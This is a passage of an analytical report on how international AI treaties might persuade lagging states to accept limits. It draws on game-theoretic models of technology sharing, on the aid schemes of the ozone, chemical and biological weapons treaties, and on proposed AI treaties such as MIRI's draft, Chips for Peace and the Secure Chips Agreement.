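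In another version, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, and the leader shares one unit every K periods. A long run without discoveries can end this arrangement. For example, if a leader two units ahead shares one unit every three periods and discovers nothing for nine periods, it will have nothing left to share when the third transfer is due. The probability of such a run is about 1% with the example's numbers. The laggard cannot tell whether the leader has run out of discoveries or is withholding them, so the race resumes. The pact can still hold if discoveries are moderately frequent and moderately valuable, and if any one of them is unlikely to be the breakthrough.

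In each version, only one of the two states is unable to see what the other is doing. Leading AI companies and their rivals both keep unreleased models, so each side would see only part of what the other has, and the paper does not solve that case. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two competing firms whose new capabilities stay hidden until they deploy them. The longer a capability stays hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and the harder it is to sustain restraint.

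### Why shared knowledge can hold where payments fail

If the leader made a single large payment to keep the laggard out of the race, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Regular payments avoid that problem, but the leader keeps advancing while the laggard stands still, so the gap grows until the laggard can no longer credibly threaten to race.

Suppose the laggard would give up for good once it fell eight units behind. The leader could then stop paying without risk. When the gap is seven, the laggard knows that the leader's next discovery will end the payments, so it would rather race while it still has some chance. The leader foresees this and has no reason to keep paying at seven. The same reasoning applies at six, and so on back to the start, so the two never make a deal.

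Sharing knowledge avoids this because it keeps the gap constant. The laggard's threat to race is as credible after twenty periods as at the start, so the leader keeps its promise.

This advantage is limited. Payments unravel only if the laggard would eventually drop out of the race and discoveries come quickly enough for both sides to see that point approaching. *The IAEA Solution* reports cases in which only payments work and others in which only sharing does. In its main example, payments would work too. The laggard gains 2.2 per period from its own research however far behind it is, so its threat never fades, and a steady payment of 3 per period starting from a gap of two would satisfy both sides. Sharing does better than paying when useful discoveries are frequent, the breakthrough is far off and a distant laggard would give up.

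Sharing holds the leader to its promise by preserving the laggard's ability to build the forbidden system. With the example's numbers, a laggard two units behind keeps its 24% chance of winning a race for as long as the pact lasts. If the leader paid the laggard instead of sharing, and made four more discoveries, that chance would fall to about 6%. In terms of the test set out earlier, the pact may lower defection (d), but if it breaks down, a defector's chance of success (s) is about four times what it would have been under payments.

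The leader could let the laggard use a tool over the internet without learning how it works. As with a payment, the leader could stop at any time, and the laggard would be no better placed to race. Revocable access is therefore safer for the leader but a less reliable promise to the laggard.

### What changes when the treaty also binds the leader

In this model, the leader goes on to build transformative AI and the laggard in effect concedes the race, whereas a restriction treaty would forbid both from building it. This mismatch is serious because the leader in the model has no reason to stop. Failures in the model come from ordinary discoveries, and the breakthrough to transformative AI is purely good for whoever makes it. A leader two units ahead values a race at 24.9 and standing still at zero, so it would not sign the treaty.

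A leader that halted all research would also run out of technology to share. Under the pact, it shares nine units on average before the race ends, which come from its continuing research. Without that research, it could share only its two-unit lead. The two states would then be level, and each would value a race at about 12.9, again compared with zero for standing still.

Both states have much stronger reason to keep the pact if the leader can give up the breakthrough and still make equally valuable discoveries that do not lead towards it. With the same numbers, both would then keep the pact whatever the gap between them. The laggard would no longer be agreeing to lose, and the leader would have an endless supply of useful discoveries. This result is partly an artefact, because all discovery in the model stops once somebody wins, which makes winning look less attractive than it would be.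 But it does show that a narrow-tools bargain depends on a steady flow of useful research that is separate from the forbidden kind.

Two other models deal with restraint by both sides. In Roussel and colleagues' model, sharing can be represented as an increase in what the loser of the race receives. If the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low, then by their formula a laggard far behind will match a leader's pause only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 4.2 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If sharing gives the loser 30% of what a safe winner gets, that threshold falls to about 2.6. For two states that are level, the same share lowers the threshold from about 1.6 to 0.8.

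In Roussel's model, a laggard becomes harder to restrain as it falls further behind, whereas in Stafford and Trager's it becomes easier. This is because racing leaves Roussel's laggard no worse off unless it wins and then loses control of the technology, while Stafford and Trager's laggard pays for research every period and suffers from its own failures. Which model fits better depends on whether the laggard sees an AI programme with little chance of winning as a waste of money or as a cheap gamble. Frontier training is expensive, which favours Stafford and Trager's model for most states, but a government that believes its survival is at stake may disregard the expense.

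Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long a mutual pause can last. The follower starts six months behind. Most of its progress comes from absorbing the leader's results, and it has fewer left to absorb as it closes in on a leader that has halted, so it would need 12 months to catch up in secret. But the stock of AI chips keeps growing during the pause, so after two years of honest compliance, a secret programme would need only 5.7 months. The leader must detect the cheating within that time, and faster detection costs more.

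In Gan's worked example, compliance by both is worth 2.5 to each state, a race 1.0 and an undetected breakout 3.2. Monitoring intense enough to expose cheating after a month on average would cost each state 27. Both states are willing to pay for enough monitoring only while the catch-up time is at least

27 × ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / (2.5 − 1.0) = 6.9 months

which stops being true in month 19. The payoffs are illustrative, so the date is not a forecast.

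Gan does not include gifts of technology, but we can add one to the example. Suppose the leader shares tools worth 0.1 to the follower and loses 0.1 by doing so. If a cheating follower lost the tools at once, the catch-up time needed would fall to 6.1 months and the pause could last longer. More realistically, a follower that cheats in secret would keep the tools until someone caught it. The catch-up time needed would then rise slightly, to 7.0 months, because the gift adds as much to the value of successful cheating as to the value of honesty, and the leader gains less from the treaty and so is less willing to pay for monitoring.

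Tools that speed up the follower's own research would do more damage. Gan finds that the pause lasts 8 months instead of 19 if the follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's pace rather than the original 13%, even though Gan assumes that the faster follower learns less from the leader. Safety research has the opposite effect. If the treaty commits the follower to do as much of it as the leader, the pause can last until month 25, because compliance becomes safer and the follower gets no closer to a breakout. In this model, sharing knowledge of how to make AI safe is better than sharing a powerful scientific tool, provided that the knowledge does not also make AI more capable.

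### Whether two equals can hold back

Sharing may eventually bring a laggard level with the leader, and the models differ on whether restraint would then survive. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, restraint works when the two firms are level. The firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader at some point pauses and waits. The two then advance together, no faster than safety research allows, because each knows that if it pulls ahead, the other will start racing again. This arrangement can last if racing is dangerous enough, although at intermediate levels of danger a race is equally stable.

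Gan finds a pause between equals much more fragile, because any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. If even a small lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. With the example's payoffs, a pause between equals can begin only if a decisive advantage requires a lead of about seven months or more.

The disagreement comes mainly from how soon each side can see what the other is doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's basic game, a firm immediately sees its rival speed up and can respond before the lead matters, while Gan's states learn of cheating late or never. Sharing technology until the two are level is therefore reasonable only if inspections are fast or small leads are worth little. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves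 the odds of victory. Equality would also be hardest to maintain in those races.

### The assumption that shared technology is harmless

*The IAEA Solution* assumes that the laggard can use any unit of technology the leader shares with no risk of failure. The leader has already tested the technology and found its faults, so the laggard need not repeat them. That is plausible for accidents. A government that receives a tested medical system, with instructions, is less likely to harm patients than one that builds its own in a hurry.

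It is much less plausible for misuse. Thorough testing by the supplier does not make a protein-design tool safer in the hands of a weapons programme. The model sets the harm from members' misuse (m × h) to zero. It also treats every unit of knowledge as one more step along the same path, so it cannot represent a tool that supplies the one step a state was missing, as the CIRUS reactor did for India. So the model can show when sharing keeps a laggard from racing, but not whether sharing makes the world safer.

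*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) drops part of this assumption. In its model, two states choose when to deploy a risky technology and how far to cut corners on safety. Helping the laggard catch up can raise or lower the danger to both. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds off on the riskiest technology until it catches up, so helping it increases the danger. If they are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly close behind, the laggard cuts corners out of frustration, and catching up makes it more careful.

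This supports sharing with a close and hostile rival, the recipient a leading state would least like to help. It is also a reason to be cautious about sharing with distant or friendly states, which look like the safe choice. Stafford and colleagues find that even making a technology safer can raise the total risk, because a modest improvement in safety can encourage states to deploy a more powerful version than they would otherwise have dared to use.

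### More than two states

Any restriction treaty would have to deal with laggards at different distances from the leader, a difficulty that two-player models leave out. In the main example, the bargain works at only one distance. A state one unit behind would race, and the leader would not bother to share with a state three units behind, which would then race as well. Stafford and Trager answer that the NPT, their case study, was in effect a bargain between two groups, but members of the same group may want different terms. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players to their game would narrow the conditions under which states choose to pause.

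Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models an offer to many states at once. Each has a local rival and would like a weapon to use as leverage. A state accepts the treaty if

payment ≥ intensity of the rivalry − cost of building the weapon − penalty for refusing

The penalty and the payment are substitutes, so a leader that can threaten a larger penalty can offer a smaller payment. Offering every state the same terms is simple, but it raises the total payment because each state receives as much as the most demanding one needs. If five states need payments of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a uniform offer totals 25. Separate deals total 15, but each one has to be negotiated.

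Verdier concludes that the sponsors do best with a mixture of approaches. They offer the treaty's standard terms to states with little to give up, and side deals to states with more to give up, such as the security guarantees that the superpowers gave their allies. They leave out the states that would need the largest concessions, and may punish them. Mexico and Peru joined the NPT quickly on its ordinary terms, while India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out. An AI treaty could also combine standard terms with side deals. Leaving out a few capable states would be harder to accept, though, if Scher and colleagues are right that a single superintelligence built outside the treaty could be catastrophic.

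Punishing outsiders also requires the leading powers to act together. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015; reviewed in H-Diplo/ISSF *Article Review Forum 68*, 2017), models this cooperation. It argues that the superpowers had to collude to coerce some states, and could do so only because most others complied voluntarily. On this view, an offer of technology is useful even if it never wins over the most resistant states, because it leaves fewer states to coerce. If the United States and China are themselves the leader and the laggard, they would first have to settle their own bargain, since the strategy depends on the two strongest powers cooperating.

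### Whether a state would wait for a better offer

Volpe advised buying out a nuclear programme before it has produced anything that would be hard to give up. Bas and Coe modelled deals to stop a state pursuing nuclear weapons, tested the model against the historical record, and reached a different conclusion. They conclude that deals are most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when others believe it is close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, but the threat behind it is harsher, because a state that breaks it faces immediate conflict and not just sanctions.

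A state that expects a generous late offer will refuse a modest early one and continue its programme. In an AI treaty, the leader's early offer is therefore weak if everyone expects the leader to offer more to a rival on the verge of success. The leader would have to commit to not improving its terms, which is hard when the alternative is war.

Their model also implies that a deal is possible only if costly conflict would follow without one. In Bas and Coe's earlier model, a state watching a rival's nuclear programme waits until a bomb seems imminent and then attacks. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard faces nothing worse than a race. If leading states would attack a data centre to stop a forbidden training run, a laggard might accept a smaller gift of technology than their model suggests. If nobody believes that threat, the gift has to provide more of the laggard's incentive to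 accept a deal, and the laggard has more reason to wait for a larger one.

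## Technology aid in the ozone, chemical and biological weapons treaties

The NPT is one of several treaties that promise technology to states that accept a ban. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and pays poorer members to replace them. The conventions against chemical and biological weapons promise help with peaceful chemistry and biology, in language close to the NPT's Article IV. The ozone treaty has come closest to making this kind of exchange work.

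### Why China and India first refused the ozone treaty

The Protocol's first targets included chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and non-flammable chemicals common in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans. At first, the Protocol offered developing countries only ten more years than rich members to make their cuts and a loose promise of information about substitutes, and China and India stayed out.

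*Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) explains that this threatened to defeat the treaty. The two countries still used only a small fraction of the world's CFCs, but together they had sixteen CFC factories and 35% of the world's people. Forecasts suggested that growing demand in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could raise CFC production to double its 1986 level, even if all four kept to the treaty's timetable.

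A Chinese government spokesman said that China, with a fifth of humanity, would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but that it would go on making ozone-depleting chemicals because it had to modernise. China and India both argued that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay to solve it. India also worried that it would come to depend on substitutes that only foreign firms could make.

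In London in June 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund and strengthened the duty to transfer substitutes. Seventeen countries joined over the next year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. China and India joined after the London deal, India more reluctantly.

### What the Multilateral Fund pays for

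The Fund covers "incremental costs", the extra expense a country bears by complying. Its current rules mostly concern hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases, so members agreed in the Kigali Amendment of 2016 to cut them too. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) sets out what a country can claim. The Fund will normally pay a factory that makes household refrigerators up to $13.76 for each kilogram of HFCs it stops using. The money can cover new equipment, patents, royalties and, for a limited period, higher running costs. A chemical producer that closes a plant can claim for lost profits, dismantling and compensation for its workers.

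Some of the Fund's rules address weaknesses that were never fixed in the nuclear bargain. Countries receive the money in instalments, and must report how they used the last one when they ask for the next. The Fund pays nothing for factory capacity added after a cut-off date (2020 or 2024, depending on the country), which limits the moral hazard that Volpe saw in buying out enrichment programmes. Recipients also help to run the Fund. In 2025 developing and developed countries each had seven seats on the committee that approves its projects.

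By mid-2025 the Multilateral Fund's committee had approved $4.28 billion for 10,198 projects. These had eliminated almost 499,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by how much damage each one does, at about $8,600 per tonne. The Fund lists a budget of $965 million for 2024–26. That is around $320 million a year, roughly three times what the IAEA's technical cooperation programme spends.

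Most of the money also went to the region with the most production to give up. Asia and the Pacific received 61% of it and accounted for 90% of the production that the Fund's projects shut down. The IAEA's aid, by contrast, goes mostly to countries that could not build a nuclear weapon.

Donors may be losing enthusiasm. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027–29, of which $335 million is left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, calls this adequate. But allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the talks that the treaty's expert panel had put the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The agreed sum is 57% of the lower figure.

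### How the trade ban worked beside the Fund

The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out. *Article 4* (Ozone Secretariat) required members to ban CFC imports from non-members from January 1990. The 1987 text also provided for a later ban on importing products that contained CFCs, which threatened non-members that exported refrigerators.

Another rule worked through the treaty's accounts, which define a country's consumption as

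production + imports − exports

Suppose a rich member of the Montreal Protocol makes 100 tonnes of an ozone-depleting chemical and exports 20, so its consumption counts as 80. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. If the 20 tonnes went to a non-member, the exporter's consumption counted as 100, and it had to make up the difference by cutting use at home. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the rule was meant to make exporters persuade their customers to join. Members could exempt a non-member that showed it was keeping to the limits, so the rule penalised unrestricted use of the chemicals rather than refusal to sign alone.

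The trade ban and the Fund seem to have influenced different people. In Pfluger's account, Chinese exporters already had a reason to switch because they wanted to keep selling to member countries. Firms that sold only within China, such as many foam makers, switched when the Fund paid them to. China's environment agency, short of money and influence, gained both by administering the Fund's projects, and it pressed for ratification. In India, where two-thirds of the users were small or informal businesses, the environment ministry expected only expense and unpopularity. India joined to get the aid and avoid the sanctions.

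Pfluger considers the aid the dominant factor in both decisions. That may be right, but the trade ban took effect the same year members created the Fund, so the timing of the new memberships cannot show how much each contributed. He also doubts that other treaties can copy the model unless they have both a clearly defined payment and a credible economic threat.

### How well members have complied

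The Protocol has 197 members. They may withdraw after four years of membership, but Finke finds that none has. The Ozone Secretariat reports that members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Almost all have also met their first HFC targets, and the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs fell in 2024.

Limiting things that governments can count helped the Montreal Protocol succeed. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on how states might coordinate attempts to cool the planet, attributes much of the treaty's success to this. Members report how much of the restricted chemicals they produce and consume, officials compare one country's recorded exports with another's imports, and scientists measure the chemicals in the air.

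The air measurements show more HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant, than members' reports can explain. In November 2026 members asked for more analysis and encouraged one another to share data, but could not agree on how to set up new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions. Because of these gaps in coverage, the measurements can show that some reports are wrong but not always which members submitted them.

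The ozone treaty can survive a gap like this because the damage grows with the quantity released, so a small violation does little harm. A treaty against superintelligence would have much less room for error if, as Scher and colleagues believe, even one superintelligence built outside it could be catastrophic. The ozone record is good evidence that a well-funded offer can bring reluctant states into a treaty, but weaker evidence that it can stop every defector.

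### The chemical weapons treaty and its export dispute

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, restricts chemicals that ordinary industry needs. Some ingredients of inks and pesticides can also be used to make mustard gas or nerve agents. The convention therefore has to protect legitimate trade as well as prevent weapons production.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's promise of technology is in Article XI. The article, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XI* page, requires members to apply the convention in a way that "avoids hampering" their economic and technological development and international cooperation in peaceful chemistry. It also gives members a right to develop and produce chemicals for permitted purposes, and bars them from keeping restrictions on trade with one another that are incompatible with the convention. Like the NPT's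 Article IV, it creates no fund and sets no amount of aid.

The convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), mainly provides training and exchanges of knowledge. This helps countries run laboratories and handle chemicals safely, but the ozone fund goes much further by paying to convert whole factories. The OPCW describes promoting peaceful chemistry while upholding the ban as "a very delicate balancing-act".

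Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention disagree about whether those that export chemicals may refuse to sell to other members. Many exporters coordinate their licences through the Australia Group, an informal club of governments that tries to keep chemical and biological weapons from spreading. Some developing countries call this discrimination, arguing that they have accepted the ban and the inspections and should not be treated as suspects by a club they do not belong to. Exporters reply that Article I forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons, so they must judge each sale for themselves.

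The treaty supports both positions, which is why the argument has lasted. The exporters kept their own controls even though an international body inspects chemical plants. This matters for an AI treaty because a leading AI state would probably also want the final decision on who receives a tool, whatever an inspectorate reported. Unless the treaty made this clear from the start, recipients could reasonably feel cheated later.

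### Why the biological weapons treaty has delivered little

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, makes nearly the same promise as the NPT. Article X, reproduced in the UN disarmament office's *International Cooperation and Assistance*, commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology. But the convention has no inspectorate to check what happens to them. It also has no equivalent of the Multilateral Fund, and each government decides for itself how much help is enough.

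Governments also disagree about what Article X is for. Many developing countries think it should bring them biotechnology in return for giving up biological weapons. Many richer members regard the convention as a security treaty and prefer to help with tasks such as drafting national laws against biological weapons. In 2024 the convention's database for matching donors with recipients held 76 requests and only 30 offers. The requests were often for equipment or broader scientific capacity, which the offers seldom covered. Members provide a good deal of health and laboratory assistance, but largely outside the convention, so a government can receive such help and still complain that Article X has given it nothing.

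The disagreement has also held up other work. Members spent years negotiating a binding protocol to strengthen the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001. Cooperation and export controls were among the most bitterly contested subjects. At the 2022 review conference, a promise to improve cooperation was key to getting any agreement, according to CBW Events' *International cooperation and assistance at WG6* (2025). The promise was cautious, as members decided only "to develop with a view to establishing a mechanism", a phrase quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

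A working group has been trying to design that mechanism since then. The draft would create a small steering group, a wider advisory group open to all members, and a trust fund. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of the August 2026 session, members had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the draft report. But the group works by consensus, and no part is final until everyone accepts the whole.

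The remaining disputes are mostly about money and control. India pointed out that the trust fund began as a charge on all members and became voluntary as members sought agreement. The United States objected to accepting contributions from donors that are not member states, although the European Union is one of the most likely donors, and the Netherlands said it would probably not give on its own if the EU could not. Importing countries still want to be able to challenge refusals to sell, while exporting countries want to decide for themselves whether to sell. Members settled part of one paragraph on trade restrictions by recalling what earlier conferences had said, but left the rest open.

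The group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal but warned that without one the whole process might implode. Some delegates have begun to wonder whether another forum would be better for biological arms control. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol of 1925. That treaty bans the use of biological weapons and has no equivalent of Article X, so its members would not have to settle the cooperation argument first.

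A vague promise of technology can therefore be worse for a treaty than a modest, specific one. Article X gave recipients a lasting grievance, which the consensus rule let them use to hold up measures that donors wanted. An AI treaty that promised "access to the benefits of AI" without naming tools, quantities or suppliers could create the same problem.

### Substitutes and steps towards the banned technology

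The ozone fund succeeded partly because of better drafting and more money, but also because its technology was easier to share. CFC substitutes could do the same jobs as CFCs, such as keeping food cold in a refrigerator. Sharing them also gave nobody a new ability to make CFCs, which China and India were already making. In the test set out earlier, the offer lowered defection (d) and left a defector's chance of success (s) roughly unchanged. The Fund may even have lowered s by paying to dismantle factories.

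Nuclear technology differs on both counts. A research reactor does not give a government the security or prestige it hopes to get from a bomb, and it may supply the plutonium for one. Biological equipment has a similar problem, because a plant that can grow bacteria for a vaccine may also be able to grow them for a weapon. Other shared technology neither replaces the banned technology nor helps to make it.

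| Shared technology | Meets the need behind the banned one? | Helps to make the banned one? |
|---|---|---|
| CFC substitutes | Yes | No |
| Radiotherapy machine | No | Hardly |
| Research reactor | No | Sometimes |
| Enrichment plant | No | Yes |
| Equipment for growing bacteria | No | Sometimes |

Giving a state a substitute for a banned technology removes some of its reason for wanting that technology. A substitute can therefore be worth more to a treaty than a gift of equal cost, such as a radiotherapy machine, which is in effect a payment. The recipient may welcome the machine but wants the banned technology as much as before.

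Whether an AI tool is a substitute depends partly on who receives it. Narrow tools might meet most of the needs of a government that wants advanced AI to treat disease and forecast floods. For a close rival that wants military superiority, the same tools would be more like the radiotherapy machine. A tool might also help its owner build the forbidden system or a weapon. That risk may be quite different for a tool that forecasts storms and one that writes software, so it has to be judged from technical evidence about each tool.

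The ozone treaty also let rich members supply the banned product without spreading the means to make it. They could produce up to 15% more than their normal limits to meet poorer members' basic needs, so that those countries would have less reason to build their own factories. Running an AI tool on behalf of other states would follow the same principle, but India's fear of relying on foreign chemicals suggests that some of those states would be wary of relying on a foreign tool.

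Rich members also gave up CFCs themselves, ending nearly all production by the end of 1995, while poorer members had until 2010. This made it harder to accuse rich members of forbidding others what they kept for themselves, as non-nuclear states have long accused the nuclear powers of doing. An AI treaty would have the same advantage if it also bound the leading state.

Even a true substitute can cause a different harm. HFCs solved the ozone problem but added to global warming, so the Fund now pays for a second conversion at some factories that it helped to convert from CFCs. The supplier of an AI tool may also discover that the tool is dangerous only after many states rely on it, and would then have to persuade them to replace it.

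## What proposed AI treaties offer to states that accept limits

Under most proposed AI treaties, the main reward for joining is continued access to AI chips. Few proposals mention superhuman narrow tools, and those that do give little detail. Permission to own chips is quite different from a supply of finished tools, because a government with chips still needs engineers, data and models to make use of them, and can also use them to train the systems that the treaty forbids.

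The proposals also differ in how much restraint they require. MIRI's draft would stop members from building more capable general-purpose AI. Most of the others would let frontier development continue under common safety rules. A lagging state would give up much less under those rules, so a smaller reward might be enough.

### MIRI's draft and the right to keep chips

Besides capping new training runs, the draft by Scher and colleagues limits further training of existing models to 10^23 operations, so a state could not download a powerful open-weight model and improve it with a large amount of extra training. In return, only members may own large clusters of AI chips. The treaty's technical body would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to anyone else. Members would have to let inspectors check how they use their clusters, and would have to switch off any chips whose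 use the inspectors could not verify. Scher and colleagues describe this supervised use as a "positive incentive" to join.

The rules for chipmaking machines are stricter. Even a sale to another member would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which starts with only the United States and China. The Council would have to consider whether the buyer might later withdraw. A factory could keep supplying a state with chips long after it had left the treaty, while the chips themselves last a few years.

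The draft comes closest to offering narrow tools in its exceptions to the training limit. The head of the technical body could authorise larger training runs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses that seem safe, subject to an American or Chinese veto. Members could build some superhuman narrow tools this way, but nothing obliges them to share the results. Under the draft's article on testing, members get no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on the NPT's but included no counterpart to that treaty's promise of technology.

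A MIRI essay on states that might stay outside the treaty proposes letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes, and having richer members give poorer ones technical help and share their costs. Cost sharing would help small countries, for which monitoring outsiders may be expensive relative to their economies. The draft treaty provides only part of this support, by having the Executive Council's members pay for the regular budget.

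The penalties are much more detailed than the benefits. A state that refused to join could not buy AI chips from members. Members would also need authorisation to sell it any chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from non-members and sabotaging forbidden research. If any state appeared to be working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres.

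Outsiders could still rent chips in members' data centres, under monitoring, unless the coalition also banned this. If renting were allowed, a poor state that never planned to own a large cluster would lose little in AI terms by staying out.

A member that leaves would give up more than a state leaving the NPT. It would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the NPT, and use that time to hand over or permanently disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

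The one-year notice period protects other states only if inspectors keep control of the chips throughout. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 top-end chips would take two years to reach the training limit. At the same efficiency, 10,000 chips would reach it in little more than a day and could exceed it a hundredfold in about four months. A government with that many chips could expel the inspectors on the day it gave notice and far exceed the limit before the year ended. The clause therefore depends on the threat of force, or on devices that let other states switch the chips off remotely.

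Most members would have no vote. The United States and China could together amend the treaty, while other members could only make recommendations. A different version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It gives every member a vote in a general conference and creates a 15-seat council. The council's ten elected members could together outvote the other five, the permanent members of the UN Security Council, on most questions. Exceptions to the training limit need a two-thirds majority, so no single state could block one for a medical project.

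In that version, however, every member pays towards the budget, and help with "beneficial uses of safe AI" depends on voluntary contributions, a weakness shared by the IAEA's aid. Lower-income states would get a vote, whereas the other draft would give them free membership without one.

### A duty to share in Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes making sharing an obligation of membership. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to common safety standards. Those that stand to gain most from AI would contribute to programmes for the others, especially in the Global South. Members would act together to keep high-risk AI from outsiders, partly through export controls. The United States and its democratic allies would lead, since they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, but most states willing to accept all three commitments could join.

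Recipients could choose from options including subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, domestic capacity-building and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to take the lead in deciding what would attract them, because their needs will differ. He admits that nobody is close to knowing what a fair and attractive scheme would look like, and that arms control bodies have often been short of money.

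He also worries that a recipient could defect and keep what it had received, such as computing hardware or model weights. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software, but this would only stop new deliveries, not recover old ones. An expelled state would immediately lose access to a subsidised online model, but it would keep any cash it had received and the engineers who had been trained.

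Chips for Peace restricts AI less than MIRI's draft, because members could still build and release dangerous models with suitable safeguards. It also does less to restrain China, the closest rival of the United States. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join, and presents shared prosperity partly as an alternative to Chinese development aid. That framing may appeal to American legislators, but China would have little reason to accept limits from a club that the United States had set up partly to compete with it.

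### Agreements that work through chips and trade

The NPT lets members export nuclear material only to states that accept safeguards on it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement on the same principle. An international AI agency would set safety standards and check states' compliance. The countries that make advanced chips would sell them in quantity only to states that met the standards, and a state that failed could regain access by complying. A state could not rely on a stockpile for long, because new generations of chips quickly replace old ones.

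This penalty is far narrower than MIRI's. Belfield and co-authors estimated that the chips in question make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a state that refused could still import ordinary electronics.

Like the IAEA, the agency would promote the technology and guard against its misuse. Belfield gives only general examples of the promotion, such as building skills and computing infrastructure and agreeing on joint projects for the public good. The agreement would probably start without China. Belfield expects some importers, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to resent the conditions. He also acknowledges that the agreement would give excluded states a reason to smuggle chips, build their own or find training methods that need fewer of them. If they succeeded, the penalty would eventually make defection more likely to succeed. In 2024 Belfield thought smuggling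 was minor and an independent supply chain was years if not decades away.

Robert Trager and others proposed in 2023 to use trade in AI products instead. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, an international organisation would certify states that enforced common safety standards at home, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If both the United States and China took part, few governments would be willing to stay out. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and others, who found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include means of enforcement. But a state that sells no AI would be affected only as a buyer, and the harm would depend on whether it could buy elsewhere.

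Scholefield and colleagues also propose their own treaty, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Public institutes would audit every model above a computing threshold, and governments would have to pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues call benefit-sharing and trade the most promising incentives for states to join, but they include neither in the provisions they recommend. A country whose developers had to stop would get nothing specific in return beyond the safety that everyone gained.

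| Proposal | What a member accepts | What it gets | What refusing or leaving costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft (Scher and colleagues) | No training above 10^24 operations; inspection of large clusters | The right to own AI chips; possible exceptions for fields such as medicine | No AI chips; force against forbidden projects; loss of clusters on withdrawal |
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Safety rules for frontier AI; joint export controls | A choice of subsidised models, computing, capacity-building or cash | Loss of frontier chips and software |
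| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | An agency's standards and monitoring | Advanced chips; a general promise of shared benefits | No advanced chips until the state complies |
| Certification body (Trager and others) | Common standards, enforced at home | Trade in AI products with other certified states | Restrictions on that trade |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Audits, and a pause if the risk is too high | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |

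Strategic benefit-sharing is a looser idea, but closer to a direct exchange. A leading state, usually the United States, would trade some of its gains from advanced AI for specific commitments. It might, for example, give a competitor narrow AI models that are useful mainly for defence if the competitor credibly stopped certain high-risk development and did not steal model weights. Sharing a medical system or an early-warning tool would leave the balance of power much as it was, but sharing the weights of the strongest models, or granting a veto over what the leader builds next, would change it. A close rival would probably demand a concession of this larger kind before ending its own frontier programme, and the leader would be most reluctant to grant it.

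### Whether access to chips is a reward

For a country that can already buy AI chips and run them without inspectors, MIRI's offer is mostly a threat, like Canada's warning to Italy about uranium. But American export controls already denied China advanced chips when Belfield wrote, so it would have gained from an agreement that restored them in return for verified safeguards.

Denying chips, unlike offering gifts, can both make refusal less attractive and make a state that refuses less likely to succeed, which lowers both d and s in the test set out earlier. Supplying chips to members raises s, since chips are the main physical input to the training that the treaty forbids. O'Keefe compares the role of chips in the agreement to that of highly enriched uranium in nuclear regulation, though he notes that chips have far more harmless uses. The safety of a treaty that supplies chips to members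 therefore depends on its inspections and its means of recovering the hardware.

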